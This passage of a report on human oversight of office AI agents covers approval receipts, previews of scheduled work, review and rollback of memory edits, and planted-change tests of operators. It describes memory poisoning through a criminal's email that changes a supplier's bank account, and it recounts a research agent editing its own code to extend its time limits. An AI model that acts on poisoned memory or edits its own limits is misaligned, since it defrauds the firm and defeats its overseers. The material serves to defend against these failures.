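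Binding the approval to the exact text of the invoice prevents this, but if the timesheet changes after the approval, the agent still has a valid approval for €1,320 and sends a bill that is now wrong. The approval therefore also has to record which version of the timesheet the invoice is based on, and expire when the timesheet changes.

*Loop Engineering* (2026) puts these requirements into a formula for coding agents. It treats an approval as a receipt r, which is valid for the current state G only if every condition holds:

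valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

An approval receipt permits an action only if the approver is entitled to approve it, the target is the one approved, and the target's current version matches the version on the receipt. The action must also be within the scope of the approval, and the receipt must not have expired or been used before. If a developer adds code to a pull request after a colleague has approved it, the approval no longer counts, even if the pull request keeps its name. Similarly, approval of one plan doesn't cover a revised plan, and permission to act on a test system doesn't extend to the live one.

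*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a similar one-use approval, which becomes invalid if the target, a value or the underlying state changes. If the agent repeats the request after a restart, the approval has already been used, so the office's customers would not be billed twice.

Strict binding is meant to make approval prompts meaningful, but it can also make them frequent again. If the manager's approval depends on the firm's entire timesheet, any entry by a colleague cancels it, and she has to approve the same invoice again. Her approval should depend only on what determines this invoice, such as the customer's hours, rate, address and payment terms. Approval of a command that runs a script should also cover the script's contents, which can change while the command stays the same.

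The agent must not be able to change these conditions itself. Passi and Singh recount how The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, ran into time limits on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend them. An agent that can edit its own approval queue could extend an expiry time in the same way. Assaraf says that a system prompt can describe a boundary but can't enforce it. The harness or a gateway should check the approval immediately before the change, using settings that the agent can't edit.

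### Work that appears in no queue

An approval queue holds actions that the agent has already proposed. A scheduled job hasn't proposed anything until it runs, a standing permission removes the need to ask, and a second agent may have a queue of its own. The manager won't see any of this coming unless the harness lists it. On a Friday at 16:00, such a list might look like this:

| When | What could happen | Source | How she can stop it |
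|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday 23:00 | A recurring invoice for €440 goes out | The invoicing service | Cancel it in the service |
| Monday 07:00 | Every overdue customer gets a reminder. Today that would be 3 customers. | A scheduled job | Disable the job |
| Monday 9:30 | 2 replies to customers go out | The delay list | Cancel them |
| At any time | The agent may accept internal meetings without asking | A permission from March, used 41 times since | Revoke it |
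| At any time | A second agent may send price enquiries to suppliers | Run 31 today | Stop the second agent |
| Only if she approves | A new customer gets a quote | The approval queue | Leave it or reject it |

The entry for Monday at 07:00 is a forecast. The job will remind every overdue customer, and nobody can know on Friday who will be overdue on Monday. A dry run with Friday's data gives the manager a rough idea, but the harness should produce a new preview just before the job runs. If the number of overdue customers has risen from 3 to 30, the harness should stop and ask. The job also needs to run during office hours so that somebody can answer.

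An agent can get stuck during an unattended job. In auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code turns to a person after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the session has no way to ask anyone, the program ends. This is safer than continuing, but an agent that stops halfway might have reminded two customers and not the third. The list should include unfinished jobs and what the agent has already done in each.

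Standing permissions are easy to forget because a user sees no more prompts after granting one. They can also cover far more than she intended. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic considers most of these rules practically the same as allowing any command, because they let the agent run whatever program it writes. Auto mode suspends such rules. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. A permission should therefore have an expiry date, and the list of permissions should show how often the agent has used each one.

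Work that one agent passes to another is the hardest to preview. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what these subagents are doing. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as though a user had written it, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has a model check the task when the first agent hands it over, while the link to the user's original request is still visible. The model also checks the second agent's actions when the results come back, but by then it can only add a warning.

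The office's simplest protection is to send both agents' requests through the same queue. The second agent should have no permissions that the first one lacks, and each request should identify the run that started the work. If the second agent requests to email a supplier, the manager would see the email alongside the day's other pending changes, with a link to run 31.

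## Showing changes to memory and standing instructions

An approval queue works for an email because the office manager can read exactly what will go out before it is sent. A memory edit is harder to preview. It does nothing when the agent writes it, and it may later affect hundreds of actions or none. The rule about Thursday afternoons was in the agent's memory for about 1,000 runs before the firm lost a meeting because of it. A reviewer has to guess how the agent will apply an edit in situations that haven't come up yet.

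Suppose the firm also lets the office agent prepare payments to suppliers. On Thursday 12 November at 21:12, a criminal who has broken into the paper supplier's mailbox uses it to email the firm new bank details. In its 21:30 run, the agent replaces the supplier's account number in memory and returns the all-clear. The supplier's next invoice, for €4,800, is due on Monday 30 November. The manager could see the change when the agent writes it, when the agent uses it to prepare the payment, or at a regular review in between.

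### When the agent writes an entry

The least intrusive display is a notice, such as a line in the chat when the agent saves new bank details. Anthropic offers developers something similar in Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents. Memory updates appear in the developer console as session events, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. An office manager doesn't use that console, so the technician would have to forward the updates to her. The updates look like any other file operation in the event stream, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, so he would also have to filter for the memory folder.

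A notice should show the old value as well as the new one. "Saved new bank details for the paper supplier" sounds helpful but can hide the fact that the agent has overwritten an existing account number, whereas "account changed from 4417 to 9032" shows it.

Version control keeps the old values automatically. Letta's *MemFS* describes the company's agents, which store their memory as text files in Git. The agent saves its edits as commits, which are versions that a technician can compare with one another. Letta presents the commit messages as a full changelog of what the agent has learned. The operator should still read the changed lines, since a message like "Update supplier contacts" would be accurate here but give almost no detail. An edit can also exist for a while before it appears in the history, because the agent may not commit it until Letta's software reminds it to.

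A diff can also understate a change. Letta loads the files in its system/ folder into the system prompt on every turn, but loads the full text of other files only when they are relevant. If the agent moves a note into that folder, Git shows a renamed file with no changed lines, even though the model now receives the note on every turn. A review page should flag such a move as a change to the standing instructions.

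Standing instructions justify a stricter procedure because they affect every run and are usually short enough for a person to read in full. The documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, recommends moving a memory into a coding project's instructions if it belongs there, reviewing the change through the project's normal process, and then updating or deleting the original memory so that the two copies don't conflict. The office could treat AGENTS.md the same way, letting the agent propose a line but only the technician add it.

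Source labels help the manager judge an entry. In Anthropic's memory stores, each version records who made the change (Anthropic, *Memory Versions*), and a developer can find out which agent and session a memory came from. But the agent may have read dozens of emails in that session, so the manager also needs a link to the one the memory came from. Even a precise label, such as "Email from the paper supplier's address", would be true in this case but wouldn't expose the criminal, who is using the supplier's own mailbox.

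A holding area keeps new entries out of the agent's memory until someone accepts them. Ding and colleagues include one in their model of a governed agent, where a new entry stays in quarantine until its authority and source have been checked. They found that almost no system enforces the authority check. DotHarness' *Memory & Dreams*, the documentation of a small agent project, describes a working holding area for memories that a background process generates. These memories stay pending and out of the model's context until the user applies them. The user can look at a diff before applying them, or discard them. If she turns on automatic updates, later memories become active without review.

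Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a similar arrangement for a whole memory store. A background job reads the store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a reorganised copy and leaves the original unchanged. The developer can adopt or discard the copy, but this protects the store only from bad reorganisations. By default, the agent also writes directly to the store while it works, and Anthropic warns that malicious text could enter the store this way and that the agent would then trust it in later sessions.

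The technician could build a stricter version from the same parts. He would attach the confirmed memories as a read-only store, which the agent can't edit, and give the agent a second store for proposals that later sessions don't receive. On Friday at 8:00, the manager might then see this:

| Pending memory change | |
|---|---|
| Entry | Bank account of the paper supplier |
| Current value | Account ending 4417, confirmed by the bookkeeper in March 2024 |
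| Proposed value | Account ending 9032 |
| Source | Email of 12 November, 21:12 (outside content) |
| Confirmed by | Nobody |
| Would affect | €4,800 due on 30 November, and all later payments |

She can phone the supplier to check, using the number in the firm's own records because the one in the email may belong to the criminal.

While the entry waits, the agent may still have access to the new account details, because the email can stay in the model's context until compaction removes it and the daily note may contain a copy. The harness should therefore also hold any payment to this supplier until somebody has decided whether the account change is genuine. If it is genuine, the hold also prevents a payment to the old account, which the supplier may already have closed.

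### When the agent uses an entry

If the manager missed the edit or accepted it too quickly, she has another chance to notice it when the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a Sources control that may appear below a personalised answer and list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails behind it. OpenAI cautions that the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Conversations shared through a link omit the list, which protects the user's private sources but prevents the recipient from seeing what the answer relied on.

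In a newsletter on agent memory, TinyFish objects that such controls don't show which parts of an answer came from memory or whose judgement those parts reflect. It calls for a record that links each substantive claim to the stored material, the person who contributed it and the conditions under which the system stored it.

A list of memories could contain everything the model received or only what changed its answer, and the two can differ greatly. GitHub (2026) explains that Copilot, its coding assistant, starts each session with the project's most recent memories in the prompt, whether or not the task needs them. OpenAI says the items ChatGPT lists contributed to the personalisation, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines this. To find out which memories had an effect, a technician would have to re-run the step without each of them, as in the case of the refused meeting. With 30 memories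 and 20 repetitions of each test, one answer would require 600 re-runs, plus 20 with all the memories in place.

For a payment, there is a cheaper way. The agent must have got the account number from somewhere, and a simple program can search for entries that contain it. On 30 November, the manager might see this:

| Payment for approval | |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Paper supplier |
| Amount | €4,800, matches the invoice |
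| Account | Ending 9032 |
| Source of the account number | Memory entry of 12 November, from one unconfirmed email |
| Last 11 payments | Account ending 4417, according to the bank |

Without the last two lines, she would see the right supplier and the right amount, and she would probably approve the payment, sending the €4,800 to the criminal. If the supplier didn't ask about the missing money until January, a December payment of the same size might have gone to the criminal too.

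Exact matching doesn't work for preferences. A note that a supplier "values quick payment" could lead the agent to pay early without any of those words appearing in the payment. A display of memory use would also have missed the payment reminder that the agent never sent.

GitHub adds an automatic check before Copilot uses a memory. In the company's example, Copilot notices during a code review that a version number has to match in three files. It saves this fact with a reason and three citations, each giving a file and a line. A later agent looks up those lines before it relies on the memory. If the code contradicts the memory, GitHub encourages the agent, in its prompt, to save a corrected version.

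GitHub tested the check by planting false memories with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. Because the planted memories contradicted the code, the test doesn't show whether agents would catch a misleading memory that fits the code. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) claims that "stale or inaccurate context is never used", which is too strong because the check depends on a model following its prompt.

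The method suits code because the citation leads to the code that the memory describes. The office agent could check that the email of 12 November exists and contains the account ending 9032, and the false entry would still pass the check. For bank details, the citation would have to lead to a supplier record that a person has confirmed. Copilot has a similar difficulty with users' personal preferences, which it cannot check against code. According to GitHub, it uses its "best judgment" to decide whether they still apply.

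### At a periodic review

Some entries are correct when the agent writes them and become wrong later. Expiry dates remove some of these automatically. GitHub deletes a Copilot memory after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart each time Copilot validates and uses the entry. This works well for coding conventions, which an agent can rediscover in the code. It would be a poor rule for bank details, because the firm could lose a correct number that it seldom needs, while a wrong number that the agent used every week would never expire. A person should recheck such entries on a set date, however often the agent uses them.

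Some systems rewrite old entries instead of deleting them. In OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process changes a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July into one that she went there in July 2026. If she cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the new memory could be false. She can correct it on a summary page, but according to OpenAI's help article, the summary may omit details, including some from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT's memory could therefore contain mistakes that she can't find on that page.

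Conflicts between entries are another warning sign. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's admission that memories in its earlier system could contradict one another. Anthropic's dreams resolve contradictions by keeping the latest value. That is sensible when a preference changes, but for the paper supplier it would keep the criminal's bank account. For anything that involves money, the system should show both values and let a person choose. If the agent has already overwritten the old number, the system has to retrieve it from the version history to show the conflict, because the memory file contains only the new one.

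Letta has a command that audits an agent's memory. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes it as a check of placement, duplication and prompt length, so a false account number in the right file would probably pass.

The manager can read the office agent's 42 weekly memory edits in about 21 minutes. A digest on Monday 16 November could put the important one first:

| Memory digest, 9 to 15 November | |
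|---|---|
| Conflict | Paper supplier: account ending 4417 (bookkeeper, March 2024) or 9032 (email, 12 November). Next payment: €4,800 on 30 November |
| Due for a new check | Discounts for 2 customers, last confirmed a year ago |
| Other edits | 41, grouped by customer and supplier |

This would still leave her two weeks to stop the payment. If the email had arrived on Friday 27 November, the next digest would have come out on the day of the payment, so a weekly review can't replace the check when the agent writes or uses an entry.

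### Undoing a memory edit

Suppose the firm discovers the fraud on 1 December, the day after the payment. The technician can correct the account number in seconds, but the false one may also be in the daily note, the session summary and a draft of the December payment. He should restore only the account number entry, because restoring the whole memory file would also undo about 100 other edits the agent has made since 12 November.

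ChatGPT users have a similar problem with copies. To remove a remembered fact, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it. She also has to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references without deleting the source. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats she kept. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

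Anthropic's memory stores keep old versions of an entry even after someone deletes it. Each version lasts 30 days, and the most recent ones stay longer. There is no restore function, so a developer retrieves the old text and writes it back. She can have the write go through only if the entry hasn't changed since she read it, so that she doesn't overwrite an edit the agent has made in the meantime. If an old version contains a password or personal data, she can redact the text and keep the record of who changed the entry and when. But if an earlier dream produced a reorganised copy of the memory store, that copy is a separate store and may still contain what she removed.

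Research systems have similar gaps. Ding and colleagues describe memory systems that let unused entries fade instead of erasing them, so the right query can still bring them back. They also discuss a 2023 interface that showed an agent's memories as visual objects users could edit and delete. Deleting an object didn't remove summaries or other copies made from it.

The completed payment is the hardest part to undo. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring a stored fact, undoing a partly finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world. The technician can restore the account number and cancel the December draft, but the firm has to ask its bank to recall the €4,800, which the criminal may already have withdrawn.

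The survey's counts suggest that researchers have paid much less attention to undoing changes than to storing and finding information:

| Stage | Works out of 435 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Audit | 88 | 20% |
| Rollback | 27 | 6% |

One work can appear in several rows. A second person coded a sample of 236 works without seeing the first set of labels, and their pooled agreement on the stages was 0.82. That is high enough to trust the difference between 269 and 27, but not small differences between stages. The researchers also searched specifically for work on rollback and other forms of control, so the low number is unlikely to be due only to gaps in the search.

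The labels show only which stages a work deals with, not whether its methods succeed. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery succeeds after an agent's state becomes corrupted, or what resources it takes. The count of 27 covers all three kinds of rollback, so the number for outside effects alone is lower. Some products, like Letta's and Anthropic's, already keep old versions of memories.

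### Objections to showing and confirming memory

Frazier and Joseph warn that people would find it tedious to use an agent that keeps asking what it may remember. They might give up on it, or agree to everything, as many do with cookie requests. Forgetting can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, a user tells the agent to forget his peanut allergy, and it later orders him a spring roll with peanut sauce.

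Memory can also be useful without a person confirming each entry. In GitHub's own comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. Merged changes aren't necessarily correct, but the firm would lose some of this kind of benefit if its agent remembered only what the manager had time to approve. She should confirm only entries that come from outside and affect money, permissions or standing instructions. If two of the agent's 42 weekly edits meet that test, confirming them would take her a few minutes, even with a phone call. The rest can go into the digest.

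Showing memory to more people can also expose private information. Copilot shares facts about a project with everyone who uses its memory feature on that project, though only work by people with write access can create them. It stores each user's personal preferences separately, but these may include direct quotes from the user, and on business plans an administrator can view them. In the office, the source of an entry might be a colleague's message about a medical appointment. The manager's page could show that the entry has a private source without letting her open it, and the colleague could be asked to confirm the entry instead. Storing shared and personal memories separately would avoid some of these cases. Ding and colleagues add that when someone leaves a group or withdraws information, every copy that other agents have made must also be deleted, and that research on shared memory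 rarely tests this.

Correct entries can mislead in combination, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose the paper supplier really does change its bank account in spring, and the bookkeeper confirms it. The agent's memory also contains a correct note that this supplier has bought the company that repairs the office printers. The agent might combine the two and pay a repair bill into the supplier's account, although the repair company still has its own. Each entry would pass a review, but a memory with 200 entries contains 19,900 pairs, too many for anyone to check in advance. The payment display could reveal this mistake, because the account number would come from an entry about another company, but there would be no number to trace if the combination affected only the tone of an email.

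## Measuring how much the operator still misses

The office manager now has a morning page, two approval lists a day and a weekly memory digest, but the firm doesn't know how many of the agent's changes she still misses. To find out, it needs a set of changes that somebody knows about in advance, because a count of the mistakes she has caught leaves out the ones she missed.

### What to measure

The firm can measure recording, display and noticing separately, and add measures for delay and for tracing effects to their source.

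| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recorded | Changes in the log, divided by all changes the agent made |
| Shown | Changes in a view the operator normally opens, divided by recorded changes |
| Noticed in time | Changes she noticed while she could still act, divided by shown changes |
| End-to-end rate | Changes she noticed in time, divided by all changes |
| Delay | Time from the change until she becomes aware of it |
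| Traceable effects | Effects that someone can trace to the state behind them, divided by all effects examined |

These measures are a proposal, not an established standard. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines similar ones for auditors. One measures whether an action appears in the record, and another measures whether the record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log that lists a database call without its arguments does well on the first measure and badly on the second. For the office agent, a memory edit should therefore count as recorded only if the log has the old text, the new text and the source. *Auditable Agents* also proves that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if no entry has a field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent got the approvals it needed.

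The median delay over all changes is a better measure than the average over those the manager noticed, which would leave out the worst cases. For changes she never noticed, the delay is counted as longer than the test. Delay also needs its own measure because it can improve when other measures don't, as it did with the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built.

### Planting known changes

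Companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails, and airport scanners can insert fake images of weapons to test the screeners. Testing an office agent's operator in this way is still a proposal. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that organisations should test human oversight as a security control instead of assuming that it works, but adds that the methods still need research.

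The technician prepares 40 changes, 20 in outside systems and 20 in the agent's memory. Each contains an error the manager could recognise from what she knows about the firm, such as an internal meeting on a day the office is closed, or 45-day payment terms for a former customer who always had 30. For each change he records a deadline and a way to reverse it. He uses only dormant customers, internal appointments and email addresses the firm controls, and he sets the harness to hold back anything the agent prepares from a planted memory.

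The harness should carry out each planted change as though the model had requested it. If the technician edited the memory file by hand, there would be no tool call to log, and the test would find a gap that doesn't exist for the agent's ordinary changes. He plants two changes a day for 20 working days, alongside the agent's usual 36. Afterwards he removes them and searches for copies, because the dreaming process may have copied a false note into other files.

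The manager works as usual and reports anything that looks wrong. Opening the right page doesn't by itself count as noticing. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' checks produced evidence of a hidden defect in 35 cases, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

The technician should also count the genuine changes that the manager questions by mistake. A manager who questioned every change would catch all 40 planted ones, but she would also question about 720 genuine ones.

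To measure traceability, a colleague who hasn't seen the list tries to find the memory behind each of ten drafts the harness held back. If he succeeds with seven, the rate is 70%.

### Finding the weakest stage

Suppose the test produces these results:

| Stage | Outside changes | Memory edits | Total | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 20 | 40 | |
| Recorded | 20 | 18 | 38 | 95% |
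| Shown | 19 | 11 | 30 | 79% |
| Noticed in time | 16 | 5 | 21 | 70% |

The end-to-end rate is the product of the three shares:

38/40 × 30/38 × 21/30 = 21/40 = 52.5%

With only 40 changes, this figure is imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions from small samples, runs from roughly 37% to 67%, so the manager could be missing anywhere from a third to more than 60% of such changes. The interval is also calculated as if the 40 results were independent, so it is too narrow if one faulty filter hid several changes at once.

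The manager noticed 80% of the outside changes in time (interval 58% to 92%) but only 25% of the memory edits (11% to 47%), and the two intervals don't overlap. The counts by stage are less informative. The most changes were lost at the last stage, where she missed nine that were on her screen, but the display left out eight, and a difference of one could easily be chance.

Seven of the eight changes that the display lost were memory edits, so the technician should repair the display of those first. He may find that the morning page covers the main memory file but leaves out the daily notes and the skills folder, which is quick to fix. If the manager kept noticing the same share of each kind of change, showing her all 38 recorded changes would raise the number she notices from 21 to about 25. The technician should then look at how the page words memory edits, since she missed six of the eleven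 it showed her. Repairing the log would add only about one more noticed change, but he should still do it soon, because an investigator can't recover an edit that was never recorded.

The 52.5% rate also depends on the mix of changes. Memory edits made up half of the planted changes but only one in six of the agent's ordinary changes. The rate would be about 71% if weighted by the ordinary mix. The firm should also report the rate for each type of change, because the 71% figure gives little weight to memory edits.

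If the manager notices 28 of 40 planted changes in a second test after the repairs, the firm can't be confident that the manager is noticing more, since chance could explain a rise of that size. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way takes roughly 100 planted changes. The technician can confirm the repair to the page with much less work, by checking whether it now shows the edits it used to hide.

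### How planted changes differ from real ones

Planted errors can be too easy to catch. The technician may choose mistakes that he finds obvious, and a manager who finds a planted error every day or two probably looks harder than one who finds a real error every few months. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch if they are in a dormant customer's payment terms, which the manager has little reason to think about, whereas an active customer might mention theirs on the phone.

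The choice of planted errors can greatly change the result. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another, a difference the researchers hadn't seen in their pilot. The firm should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes its agent has made, and keep the same mix of error types when it repeats the test.

Telling staff about the test changes what it measures. After seeing the first-round results, one participant in that experiment began to suspect "a trap in the questions". About the same share did extra checks in both rounds (92% and 91%), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but an office manager who knows the test starts on Monday will probably do better that week than in an ordinary one.

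A secret test would avoid this, but she might reasonably feel that her employer had set a trap for her. The firm could tell her that planted changes will appear sometime during the year, get her agreement, and promise to use the results to improve the system rather than to rate her. Even then, the measured rate is probably somewhat higher than her usual rate.

### Testing the memory software by itself

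No display can show information that the memory software didn't keep. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, or AOEP-v0 (June 2026), to test whether the software keeps the necessary information. The test needs no human operator.

The protocol sends a memory system a stream of events, one at a time. In one example, a user saves a billing value, the system restarts and receives the same write again, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. Each event has fields that an ordinary memory entry lacks, including a key that identifies duplicates, links to the entries it replaces or contradicts, a trust level for the source, and a permission epoch (a number that goes up whenever permissions change). Each event also has one of eleven operations, such as write, delete, quarantine or rollback.

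The test ends with neutral questions, and the answers are used to build a snapshot of the system's state: deletions, rollbacks, unresolved conflicts and current permissions. Fixed rules then determine whether the system passed, without using a language model as judge or relying on the system's report that it behaved correctly.

AOEP-v0 gives two scores. One counts the duties a system fulfilled, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict. The other counts checks for things that must not happen, such as a deleted value reappearing. A single score would overrate a system that stores nothing, since such a system can't leak anything.

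The pilot covered nine patterns of faults:

| System | Duties fulfilled, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Raw text, most recent events | 7 | 40 |
| Raw text, complete history | 7 | 40 |
| Raw text, search by meaning | 7 | 40 |
| Imitation of Mem0, a memory product | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's own software, run locally | 3 | 36 |

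The three systems that stored raw text could detect that a user had deleted something, because the text recorded the deletion. They failed to report the current permission epoch, block a task whose permission had been revoked, point out a conflict or log a rollback. They had no fields for this information, so better searching didn't help. The two Mem0 setups did worse because they reduced each event to short facts and lost the extra fields. Mem0's own software also still retrieved a deleted billing address and an attacker's address.

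Changing the language model made little difference. With the complete history, four small models each fulfilled four to seven of the seven duties. On recordings of real actions in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, the reference program fulfilled all seven, and the other systems fulfilled three to six.

Ding and colleagues call this a pilot, not a benchmark, and say it shouldn't be used to rank Mem0 or other products. They haven't added the missing fields to a system that extracts facts and tested it again, which would best explain the result. If the score rose to near the maximum, the missing fields would be the problem; otherwise, extraction itself might be destroying information. The protocol also doesn't measure how much effort recovery takes. Because the reference program was built from the same rules, its perfect score shows only that the duties are achievable. A system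 could also fulfil all 15 duties even if its operator never opened the page that showed them.

### Other tests of records

*MemAudit* (2026) tests whether information about a user can be recovered from an agent's memory after a conversation. Every system, including one with no memory, completed at least 99.87% of its tasks, so task success is almost no evidence of what an agent has kept. *MemAudit* also separates memory failures from cases in which the user never disclosed the information. Similarly, if the harness in the office test fails to carry out a planted change, the technician should leave that change out of the 40.

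*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether someone can use records to answer questions about a particular decision, such as who authorised it. Only eight of its 64 synthetic cases have sufficient evidence. A simple rule that treats any trace as sufficient accepted 56 cases and was wrong about 48 of them, or 75% of all cases. That percentage depends on how many incomplete cases Solozobov built, so it doesn't estimate how often real logs fall short. The result shows why a buyer should ask a vendor to answer a specific question from the log, rather than just confirm that a log exists.

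In a smaller pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied a similar method to one trace from each of six vendors' systems. The traces were between 42.9% and 85.7% complete, and the agent's reasoning was a common gap. The traces were written to demonstrate the analysis software, and one person classified them, so the figures are weak evidence about the vendors' products in real use.

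These tests score records or memory. None measures whether an operator notices changes during her ordinary work, so the office still needs its own test.

### Who should run the test, and when

In a small firm, the technician can plant the changes, but he also built the morning page and may avoid planting errors he knows it hides, so the bookkeeper should choose some of the changes and count the results. A larger organisation could give the job to its internal auditors. A vendor can supply the tools but shouldn't be the only one to evaluate its own display.

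Twice a year seems reasonable for the full test, though no evidence supports a particular interval. Some changes to the system call for repeating at least part of it sooner:

| What changed | What may have gone wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent makes different kinds of changes or describes them differently | All stages |
| Tool | The log or page doesn't cover the new actions | Recording and display, then noticing |
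| Memory store | The log no longer recognises memory edits or their sources | Recording, display and traceability |
| Page or filter | Some changes no longer appear, or are harder to spot | Display and noticing |
| Operator | She doesn't know the firm's customers yet | Noticing |

Checking recording and display takes no operator time. After every update, a script can plant ten harmless changes and check whether each appears in the log and on the page. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating any missing event as a failure of the trace and keeping the gap visible in the record. It also warns that logging can slow an agent down or use some of its token budget. If the firm wants to know whether a new model has made changes harder to notice, it should therefore keep the logging unchanged until it has run the test with both models.
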